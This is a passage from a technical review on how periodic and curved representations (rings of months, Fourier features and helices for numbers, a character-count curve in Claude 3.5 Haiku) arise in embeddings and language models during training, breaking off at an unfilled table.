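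Karkada and colleagues checked this with a tiny matrix of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. The months returned to their proper order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers selected the best helper words by their affinity with the months' embeddings, which makes success more likely. Adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

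Given this result, a model probably does not need to compare the months with one another to arrange them in a ring. It can place each month separately, based on the seasonal words that appear near it.

### Stronger modes first

The theory so far doesn't describe how embeddings change during training, because Karkada and colleagues calculated them directly from the eigenvectors. To explain the order of learning, we need a model of training, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved one exactly in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They wanted to explain why children learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as between birds and fish.

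Their network has two layers of weights and no activation function, so its output is W₂W₁x for an input x. The inputs are items such as a canary or an oak, and the outputs are properties such as "can fly". With uncorrelated inputs, squared error and a small learning rate, the weights follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where Σ holds the correlations between items and properties, and τ sets the unit of time. A singular value decomposition, which extends eigenvectors to matrices that need not be symmetric, splits Σ into modes. Take one mode of strength s, and let both layers carry it with the same small weight c. The network as a whole then expresses it with strength a = c². The equations reduce to τ dc/dt = c(s − a), and therefore

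τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. It later levels off at s. Starting from a tiny value ε, it takes a time of about

(τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

to come within ε of its final value. Apart from the logarithm, a mode that is half as strong takes twice as long.

The second layer is essential for modes to be learned at different times. Each layer's update contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so a mode that has hardly begun to grow also grows slowly. In a network with only one layer, Saxe and colleagues found that learning a mode takes a time of τ·ln(s/ε), which depends only logarithmically on s, so all modes are learned at about the same time.

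Word embeddings resemble the two-layer network because they, too, enter as a product. Inner products multiply one word's vector by another's, and gradient descent towards M gives each mode the same equation for a, up to the unit of time. We can therefore combine the two theories to work out how a ring of months would form. This is an illustration, not an observation from either paper. It takes σ = 1, scales the first harmonic's strength to 1 and starts every harmonic at 0.001. With time in units of τ, the harmonics reach the following shares of their final strength:

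| Time | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonic (strength 1) | 0.1% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second harmonic (strength 0.27) | 0.4% | 5% | 45% | 99% | 100% |
| Third harmonic (strength 0.12) | 0.8% | 3% | 9% | 51% | 92% |

The plain circle forms first. Its cosine and sine have equal strength, so they grow together, and the months should open into a ring without first forming a line. At time 5, the radius of the second harmonic is only 12 percent of the circle's, compared with 52 percent at the end. The second and third harmonics take about 3.0 and 5.7 times as long as the first with this starting value, or 3.7 and 8.3 times as long if we ignore the logarithms. A narrower exponential curve would bring the times closer together. Without the logarithms, the factors cannot exceed 4 and 9 at any width.

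In this example, Fourier sparsity rises and then falls. The three harmonics start out equally faint. The first accounts for 98 percent of their combined strength at time 5, when the months form a smooth, simple shape, as in the first of the two accounts. Its share falls to 72 percent by the end as the other frequencies strengthen. In the modulo-113 network, the spectrum instead became much sparser during cleanup.

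Other seasonal words also affect when the ring appears, because training works on the whole vocabulary and the timing depends on the strength of the seasonal mode across all words. A larger seasonal vocabulary would make the ring appear earlier relative to unrelated features, but the order of the harmonics would still depend on the shape of K. The calculation is less direct for years, because subtracting the mean mixes modes that training learns separately.

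### Does the loss decide the order?

The formula for learning times assumes squared error, but language models minimize cross-entropy in next-token prediction. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) examined both losses using a simplified model in which every context, meaning the text before the next word, has its own freely adjustable vector. They constructed a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted each column's average from its entries.

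Under squared error, the model is a two-layer linear network of the kind that Saxe and colleagues solved, and each mode appears at a time proportional to 1/s. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no proof for cross-entropy, but in their experiments the modes that ended up largest also started to grow earlier. The modes grew without limit, as expected under cross-entropy. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer categories, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

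The same paper also shows how to remove the order. Suppose half the classes in a classification task have R times as many examples as the rest. With R = 10, distinctions among the common classes have a strength of √10, or about 3.2, the contrast between common and rare classes has a strength of 2.3, and distinctions among the rare classes have a strength of 1. Multiplying the error on each example from a common class by 1/√10 makes all the strengths equal. In a simulation with this weighting, the network learned every mode at the same time. The order therefore depends on both the data and the loss.

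This objection applies only weakly to the months. The weights work in the classification task because common and rare distinctions involve different examples. Every harmonic of the year involves all the months, so no choice of weights for single months can make the harmonics equally strong. Weights that depend on the interval between two months could change the order, for instance if the loss counted only the entries that pair each month with itself or with the month half a year away. Zhao and Thrampoulidis demonstrated simultaneous learning only for the unbalanced classes, not for language.

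The starting weights also matter. Weak modes take a long time to appear because their initial values are tiny. Large random embeddings would contain every frequency from the start, as those of Ding and colleagues did.

### From rings to chords and the night sky

Low frequencies come first in the example only because they are the strongest, and in one musical case they are not. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a calendar to any group of symmetries, a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If no move changes the entries of M, the embeddings consist of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest pieces from which every matrix representation of the moves can be built. For shifts around a ring, they are the familiar waves.

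The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. It tests for symmetry under transposition, which shifts every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. A matrix with this symmetry explained 82 percent of the variance in the chords' co-occurrence matrix with 19 adjustable values, compared with 300 in the full matrix. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

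The strongest plane in the chord embeddings had frequency 5, which places chords one semitone apart at 150 degrees from each other. A fifth is seven semitones, or three full turns less 30 degrees, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours, as in the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. If word2vec learned these embeddings from small starting weights, the theory of Saxe and colleagues implies that it would learn this high-frequency circle first.

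For stars and constellations, the moves are rotations of a sphere, and the waves become spherical harmonics. The first three harmonics are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and later ones vary faster across it. Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected from language models for 188 objects in the sky. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the positions on the sphere matched with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. The next set of harmonics, which a plain sphere would lack, matched at 0.73, compared with 0.17 when shuffled. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in the predicted order of strength.

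The sphere was much fainter in word counts from four astronomy books, with a similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues had picked these books from 24 because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky, so some agreement was likely. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would yield a sphere as clear as the one in the language model.

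### How far this reaches into language models

The theorems about months, chords and stars concern word embeddings. They need not apply to a language model, which computes a new representation at every layer and can use the whole context. But Karkada and colleagues also found the ring of months and the curve of years in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, when they used prompts such as "The month of the year is January". May stayed out of place through all the layers when the prompt was only the month's name, but moved towards its proper position from layer to layer when the prompt was the full sentence. Co-occurrence can account for the ring, but the model needed context to correct the position of May.

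The representations of years also had a periodic structure that the theory does not predict. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar representations because Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

These comparisons and the reanalysis of the night sky use fully trained models. They support the link between text statistics and final geometry, but the order in which the harmonics appear remains a prediction for full language models. One could test it by taking the Fourier transform of the months' representations at successive checkpoints and checking whether frequency 1 rises before frequency 2. In the 0.7-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues followed, the embeddings matched next-token statistics best at the beginning of training, which is indirect evidence that simple statistics have an early influence.

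## Periodic number representations in language model pretraining

Researchers have followed the embeddings of numbers, but not those of months, through pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The number embeddings contain circles much like those in networks that learn modular addition, although ordinary numbers never wrap around. Because the list of numbers has no natural end, these circles are easier to describe by period than by frequency. On a circle with period 10, every ten numbers make one full turn. In this section, "sparsity" means Fourier sparsity.

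### The helix in trained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the Fourier transform of the number embeddings in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with any of these periods repeats every ten numbers, so its value depends only on a number's last digit.

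They fine-tuned the model to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7 percent accuracy, then filtered waves out of the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. Accuracy fell to 27 percent without the waves of period 10 or less, and to 6 percent without the longer ones. Removing the long waves from the MLP layers produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from the attention layers produced answers that were off by less than 6. The long waves therefore determine the answer's approximate size, and the short ones determine its last digit.

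The same model trained only on addition, from random weights, had no such peaks and reached only 94.4 percent accuracy. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 54 percent when trained from scratch, but 100 percent when Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed embeddings from the pretrained model. Pretraining on ordinary text had therefore given those embeddings something useful for addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a number line. In their description, the representation of a number a is

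h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, places these nine quantities in the model's space. With a single period this would be an ordinary helix, and with four, several circles share one line. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the circle with period 100 tell them apart. (For period 2 the sine is zero at every whole number, so that "circle" is just two points.)

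To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, an addition problem and replaced the model's representation of the first number with the helix approximation of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real representation, 6.13 for its first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

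Similar helices appear in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-J, however, the nine principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks, including whole-number division by 5, so its number representations must contain some structure that the helix formula leaves out.

### Peaks without separable classes

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are much more common than this kind of computation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found them in every language model it examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. The list has peaks presumably because people favour round numbers.

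Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish spectral convergence, where the Fourier transform has peaks at these periods, from geometric convergence, where a linear probe can classify the numbers by their remainder after division by T. When T is 10, for example, the probe classifies them by last digit.

For N embeddings e(n), the power at period T and its harmonics is

Φ_T = Σ ‖F(ℓ/T)‖², with F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

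where ℓ runs from 1 to T − 1 and n from 0 to N − 1. If we group the numbers into classes by remainder, Φ_T/N is exactly the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
- For any T, any power C and any margin ε, there are embeddings with Φ_T above C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

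The first part is slightly too strong. When all class averages coincide, the logistic regression that Fu and colleagues use gives every class the same probability, but other linear classifiers can do better than chance. For example, if the numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0. Labeling negative positions even and positive positions odd is still correct for four of the six numbers.

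For the second part, the proof writes each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder, and sets e(n) = Ar + Bm. Here A separates the classes and B spreads each class out. Take the numbers 0 to 7 with T = 2 and A = 1:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Position with B = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

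In both rows, the positions of the odd numbers add up to 4 more than those of the even numbers, so Φ₂ = 4²/8 = 2. With B = 0.1, a cut at 0.65 separates even from odd perfectly. With B = 1.2, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies five of the eight correctly. With 1,000 numbers, it would classify 501 correctly. The second row still has a peak, with more than twice the power of the neighbouring frequency.

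The example works only if A and B act along the same line. The project page for *Convergent Evolution* describes them as vectors on independent axes, but a probe could then ignore B's axis and read off the remainder.

A Fourier spectrum can show a strong peak even when a probe classifies poorly, because the Fourier transform pools all the numbers, whereas a probe classifies each one separately. Suppose the even numbers are shifted up by 0.1 and the odd numbers down by 0.1, on top of random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 is about 11 times the power at other periods, yet the best threshold correctly classifies only 54 percent of the numbers as even or odd.

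In a space with many dimensions, the class averages have to differ along a direction in which each class is narrow. Let J be the largest ratio, along any direction, of the variance between the classes to the variance within them. Fu and colleagues show that

Φ_T / (N(T−1)·v_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N·v_min)

where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest variances within the classes along any direction. When these two are far apart, Φ_T says little about J.

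### One training text, different geometries

Fu and colleagues trained several networks from scratch, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The researchers fitted each probe to 90% of the numbers and tested it on the rest.

The probe scores are Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), as a percentage, so chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100. For last digits, the transformer scored 85, which means the probe was right for about 87 percent of the held-out numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, scored no better than chance.

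The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio J was about a hundred times smaller. This was because its embeddings varied far more in some directions than in others, and this variation hid the differences between last digits. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the plain frequency list, which suggests that its number embeddings recorded little beyond how common each number is. How common a number is doesn't reliably indicate its last digit. For example, 10 and 990 both end in 0, but 10 is far more common.

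Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changed nothing. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 39 for last digits and 85 for even and odd. They also reduced the ratio v_max/v_min from 8,569 to 1,048, as the theory would suggest.

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer networks that also process text with a running memory, did almost as well as the transformer. All three models' scores depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72.1 to 85.4 and Gated DeltaNet's from 69.7 to 77.8, but lowered Mamba-2's from 80.1 to 76.7. The spectra hardly changed between optimizers. AdamW still updated the embeddings in the Muon runs, so the difference in scores must have come from how the rest of the network developed.

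A probe can score low even when the information is present. The transformer scored only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71 percent. But the last digit determines this remainder, so reading the digit first and then converting it would give the right answer at least 87 percent of the time. The direct probe has to group digits such as 2 and 7, and it presumably fails because they lie in different parts of the space.

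Probes on the transformer stayed near chance for division by 3, 7 and 9, because a number's last digit gives no information about these. Larger pretrained models score higher. The embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 98.8 for division by 3 and 84.4 for division by 7.

### What the model needs from the text

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training text. The table gives the scores for last digits:

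| Training condition | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number token per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | Chance |

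All ten conditions produced nearly the same Fourier peaks. In the last one, Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurs overall. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce the peaks. This is likely because these models use the same matrix for embeddings and output weights. To predict common numbers more often than rare ones, a model needs output weights that reflect how common each number is, and because the matrix is shared, the periodic pattern of these frequencies also appears in the embeddings.

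Replacing a document's number sequences with sequences from other documents breaks the link between each number and the words around it but keeps the order of numbers within each sequence. The drop from 85.4 to 28.8 shows that the surrounding words matter a great deal. The remaining 28.8 must come from relations among the numbers.

Limiting each segment to one number has the opposite effect, because the model can't relate numbers to one another, but it still scored 45.0. Similarly, the months that Karkada and colleagues studied formed a ring even without data on how often months occur together. Word2vec scored only 29.3 on the unchanged text, so the transformer extracts more from the words near a number than simple word embeddings do.

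The difference between one number per segment and eight suggests that interaction between numbers also helps. But segments with only one number tend to be shorter, so some of the difference may come from missing context, which the windows show has a large effect on its own.

The number line in the helix may also reflect how often numbers occur in the training text. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, compared nine models trained on four collections of text. Where large numbers were less rare, they tended to lie farther apart on the model's number line, making it less compressed. With only four collections, other differences between them could easily produce this correlation.

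### Gradual emergence in pretraining

In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained with Muon, the peaks and the separability of the classes developed together, even though frequency alone produces the peaks. Their appendix plots Φ_T alongside probe accuracy for periods 2, 5 and 10, and for each period both curves rise smoothly from the start of training. They report no sudden jump of the kind that occurs in grokking.

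They attribute the smooth rise to the variety of the training text. The model went through it about once, so it could not first memorize a small, fixed set of examples and generalize later.

The result gives little support to either order of events. Φ_T measures the absolute power at a period, so it would rise if all the embeddings grew by the same factor, even though the spectrum had become no sparser. Tracking Fourier sparsity would require dividing Φ_T by the total power across all frequencies.

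A probe for last digits also does not show that the digits form a circle, since it would work equally well if they formed ten clusters in no particular order. Fu and colleagues fit a circular probe, which projects the embeddings onto a circle and tests whether each digit has its own angle, but they describe it only for models trained on addition. The gradual rise shows when numbers with different last digits became separable, but not whether the digits already formed a ring or were still separate clusters.

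No study appears to have measured when the helix itself forms by fitting it to successive checkpoints. This should be possible for at least one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined, because EleutherAI has published checkpoints from throughout Pythia-6.9B's training. One could test whether the number line appears before the circles. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods are larger. If stronger modes appear first, as in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the circle with period 100 should form before the one with period 10, and the split into even and odd should come last. The theory may not apply to a full language model, but a reversed order would count against it.

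### Learning addition without text

Models can also learn separable classes from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random initialization only on addition problems, using both optimizers and two random seeds for each.

On numbers of up to nine digits, all the runs converged to the same spectrum, and the probes for division by 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect. Training and test accuracy rose smoothly, without grokking. The circular probe identified the last digit correctly for 84 percent of held-out numbers.

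Results varied for addition of numbers with up to three digits. Only about 500,000 such problems have sums below 1,000, and each appeared about 1,000 times in training. With AdamW, one seed grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never generalized. With Muon, the peaks fell at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. The remainder probes stayed near chance in all these runs, including the one that grokked, so a transformer can learn to add without separable remainder classes in its embeddings.

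The explanation lies in how the tokenizer divides numbers. It splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so the model has to add 512,700 and 300,600 one group at a time. The last groups give 700 + 600 = 1,300, of which the model writes 300 and carries 1. The first groups then give 512 + 300 + 1 = 813. In general, each group of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. Long addition therefore contains modular addition, the task for which the small networks developed their circles. When both numbers and their sum fit into single tokens, nothing wraps around, and the training problems give no reason to prefer 1,000 to any larger modulus.

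As a more direct test, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The one that split numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual peaks and separable classes, while the one that turned most six-digit numbers into single tokens led to neither. This is good evidence that tokenization has an effect, although the second tokenizer also needs up to a million number tokens, so each embedding receives far less training.

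The number base also matters. In base 10, the probes succeeded for division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into two independent problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5. For example, a last digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 must be 7. Addition modulo 15 splits into modulo 3 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

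This explanation must be incomplete. In any base, whether a sum is even depends only on whether each of its two numbers is even, so the model trained in base 16 could at least have learned parity separately. The modulo-113 network also developed circles, at frequencies that followed no obvious rule, even though 113 is prime. The base-16 model may likewise have used circles that a probe for remainders cannot detect.

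### From spectra to function

Fu and colleagues warn against concluding from a spectrum that a model has learned modular structure, and they name Nanda and colleagues and their own earlier work with Zhou as having done so. The warning is sound for studies that look only at embeddings, but these two also intervened on their models. Nanda and colleagues deleted the circles, Zhou and colleagues filtered out waves, and in both cases the answers got much worse. Theorem 1 also has little bearing on the modulo-113 network, because 113 is prime and the network's numbers therefore have no repeating remainder classes to separate.

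The warning applies more to the peaks in GPT-2-XL's embeddings. Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Their results show that later computations use waves, but not that those computations depend on the peaks in the embeddings. The success of GPT-2-small with pretrained embeddings is indirect evidence of that dependence, because those embeddings also contain a lot of other information about numbers.

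Fu and colleagues' experiment to connect geometry with performance has a similar limitation. They fine-tuned two transformers on addition, and the one pretrained on unchanged text learned faster than the one pretrained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. Both had Fourier peaks, so peaks alone do not explain the advantage. But random numbers also prevent a model from learning which numbers are large or what they usually count, which could also make it learn addition more slowly.

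*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that the number embeddings of eight models from three families shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. This agreement is also limited evidence that the models learned to use those frequencies. If the peaks come from how often each number appears in training text, models trained on similar text could share them without using them. The paper's probes are more convincing, since most of them recovered over 90 percent of held-out numbers from the models' internal representations. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) provides stronger evidence through an intervention, reporting that adjusting embeddings to follow the common pattern more closely can improve a model's arithmetic.

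Interventions do not always confirm that a model uses the features probes find. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found waves of period 10 in the representations of counts at the last measured position of every model it tested. Its interventions indicated that these periodic and digit features accompany the answer but do not cause it, with one exception in Gemma 4 26B.

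A model may fail on new problems even when probes can read the answer from its internal representations. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digits of the two numbers being added but could hardly read the last digit of their sum. Additional training on numerical properties let probes read the sum's last digit with 84.8 percent accuracy, but the model still failed when the numbers had more digits than those it had trained on.

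## The character-count curve in models that break lines

Language models keep track of some quantities that aren't written in the text, such as the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count on a curve. A family of sparse features describes the same curve, so sparsity here means dictionary sparsity.

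Many emails, program files and court rulings have lines of limited width, and a model that continues such a text must predict where each line ends. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up their lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. One test prompt had a limit of 50 characters and stopped after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model has to predict a line break first. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits because it would bring the line to only 46.

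### How the model builds the count

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's early-layer representations. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

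A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with either a straight line or a curve such as a helix, because the probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily.

The model uses the curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line just by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within the same six dimensions.

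They argue that a curve is a good compromise. Placing 150 counts on a straight line, far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, would require some very long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends repeatedly through a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. The bends are ripples like those in the ring of months.

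Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the preceding line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the character count, based on a number of tokens times the average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. For example, a head might attend to the line break for 8 tokens and then spread its attention over up to 8 more. Its output would favour a count of about 32 while it attends to the line break, and about 64 once the line break is out of range.

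The output of each first-layer head varies almost entirely along one line, but the heads switch at different character counts, so the sum of their outputs bends. Five first-layer heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers predicted it with an R² of 0.97.

### How the model decides to break the line

At each line break, the model represents the width of the line that just ended on another curve. It uses attention to compare the two curves and determine how full the current line is. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier one, and attends most to tokens whose keys have a large inner product with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found boundary heads whose weights twist the two curves so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when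 the current line is nearly full.

A circle shows why detecting the approaching end of a line of text takes more than one dimension. Say a count of i characters sits at 2i degrees and a line width of k characters sits at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the inner product of the rotated count and the width is cos(2(k − i − 5)°), which peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If counts and widths were placed along a straight line instead, their inner product would be proportional to i times k, so it would grow throughout the line of text without peaking at a fixed distance from the end.

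The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous; one head, for example, gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs places each number of remaining characters at a different point on a two-dimensional curve.

Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes the final decision linear. In an idealized version with one axis for each quantity, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 9), because 8 characters remain and the word with its space needs 9. The tin prompt is at (8, 4). The straight line where the two quantities are equal separates words that fit from words that don't.

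Gurnee and colleagues found a separating plane from the average representations and tested it on real text. For pairs of positions where only one required a line break, the plane ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time. Some errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word.

### One curve, many features

The researchers first came across the curve through sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these track the character count. One seemed to be active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and features for higher counts cover wider ranges. At most counts two features are active, and the balance between them shifts as the line gets longer. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve with only slight kinks.

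The number of features that cover a curve depends partly on the autoencoder. When Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders tiled a circle, each extra direction lowered the penalty on the coefficients by less than the one before. With n evenly spaced directions, a point midway between two neighbours has a total coefficient of 1/cos(180°/n), which is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24.

Michaud and colleagues also asked what happens when a curve competes with rarer features for places in the dictionary. They treated training as an allocation problem in which the autoencoder minimizes

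Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of dictionary directions assigned to it and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. An ordinary feature needs one direction and gains nothing from a second. A curve's loss may instead decline gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). If the frequencies of the features fall as i^(−(1+α)), a common curve can absorb most of the dictionary when β is smaller than α. In a simulation with one such curve, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

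A plain circle should not cause this problem, because the excess coefficient falls with the square of n and soon becomes negligible. Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling did not occur when the points varied in distance from the centre. They leave open whether autoencoders trained on real models waste directions in this way. In Haiku, the character-count features were similar across dictionaries of different sizes, though some split according to line width. This is modest evidence that the curve did not keep absorbing features.

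The limit on how many features may be active at once also matters. Bhalla and colleagues varied it for simulated mixtures of the same known curves. With a low limit, pieces of a curve ended up in features that also served other curves. With a limit of about four, a compact group of features spanned each curve. With a high limit, many redundant features responded to the same points.

Finding many sparse features at a checkpoint does not show that the character-count curve has broken up. If one autoencoder describes the count with three features and another, at a later checkpoint, uses thirty, the second may just divide the same curve more finely. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the representations themselves. If the curve is intact, the average representations for 40 and 41 characters should be close together, and a few principal components should describe all the counts. If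 it has broken into separate states, there should be gaps between neighbouring counts.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other, and these groups recovered the shapes of the simulated curves.

### A small transformer learns to break lines

Gurnee and colleagues examined Haiku's curve after it had formed. Chaudhari presented *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a study of how such a curve forms, at a 2026 ICML workshop. The abstract describes a small transformer that learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width.

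According to the abstract, the model went through a phase change during training, driven mainly by the emergence of a one-dimensional ordered curve for the character count. At the same time, the transformer began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the character-count subspace had no effect early in training, but as the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation increasingly raised the loss and suppressed line-break predictions.

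The ablations suggest that the curve became useful as it formed. In the modulo-113 network, interference from memorized answers hid the circles' contribution until cleanup, but the abstract mentions no such interference in the line-breaking transformer. It says that the curve converged, unlike the number line in Singh's transformer, which broke down with further training.

If Chaudhari took the removed subspace from the finished network, the ablation would have missed an earlier representation of the count in other directions, and the absence of an early effect would mean less. The abstract doesn't specify where the subspace came from. It also reports no dictionary features, so it can't show whether a smooth curve came before sparse features.

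The fixed width simplifies the task. The transformer still has to count characters, but it can learn the width once and store it in its weights. Haiku must infer the width from each text, so Chaudhari's result is better evidence about how the counting curve forms than about how boundary heads come to compare two curves.

A simulation by Gurnee and colleagues shows that separate points can in principle join into a rippled curve. They confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in a fixed circular order and repelled all others. The points settled into a closed curve with ripples, though sometimes they got stuck in a worse arrangement. The simulation assumes the order of the points and the forces between them, so it illustrates the second of the two accounts but does not show that training works this way.

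### Escape from a saddle

Chaudhari also found that during the transition, the updates to the attention weights had low rank, meaning that they combined only a few patterns, and the loss temporarily had a direction of negative curvature. Chaudhari interprets both as signs that training was escaping a saddle point. Smaller starting weights made the transition slower.

A saddle is a point where the loss has no slope, but curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others. Take a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv and should be 1. Its loss is

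L = ½(1 − uv)²

At u = v = 0, the slope is zero, so a network that starts exactly there never learns. If both weights grow together, the loss falls, and the curvature in this direction is −1. If one becomes positive and the other negative, the loss rises, and the curvature is +1. Gradient descent with small steps follows

du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

Near zero, the sum u + v grows exponentially while the difference u − v shrinks, so the weights leave the saddle along the direction of negative curvature. Starting from u = v = 0.01, the equations give:

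| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
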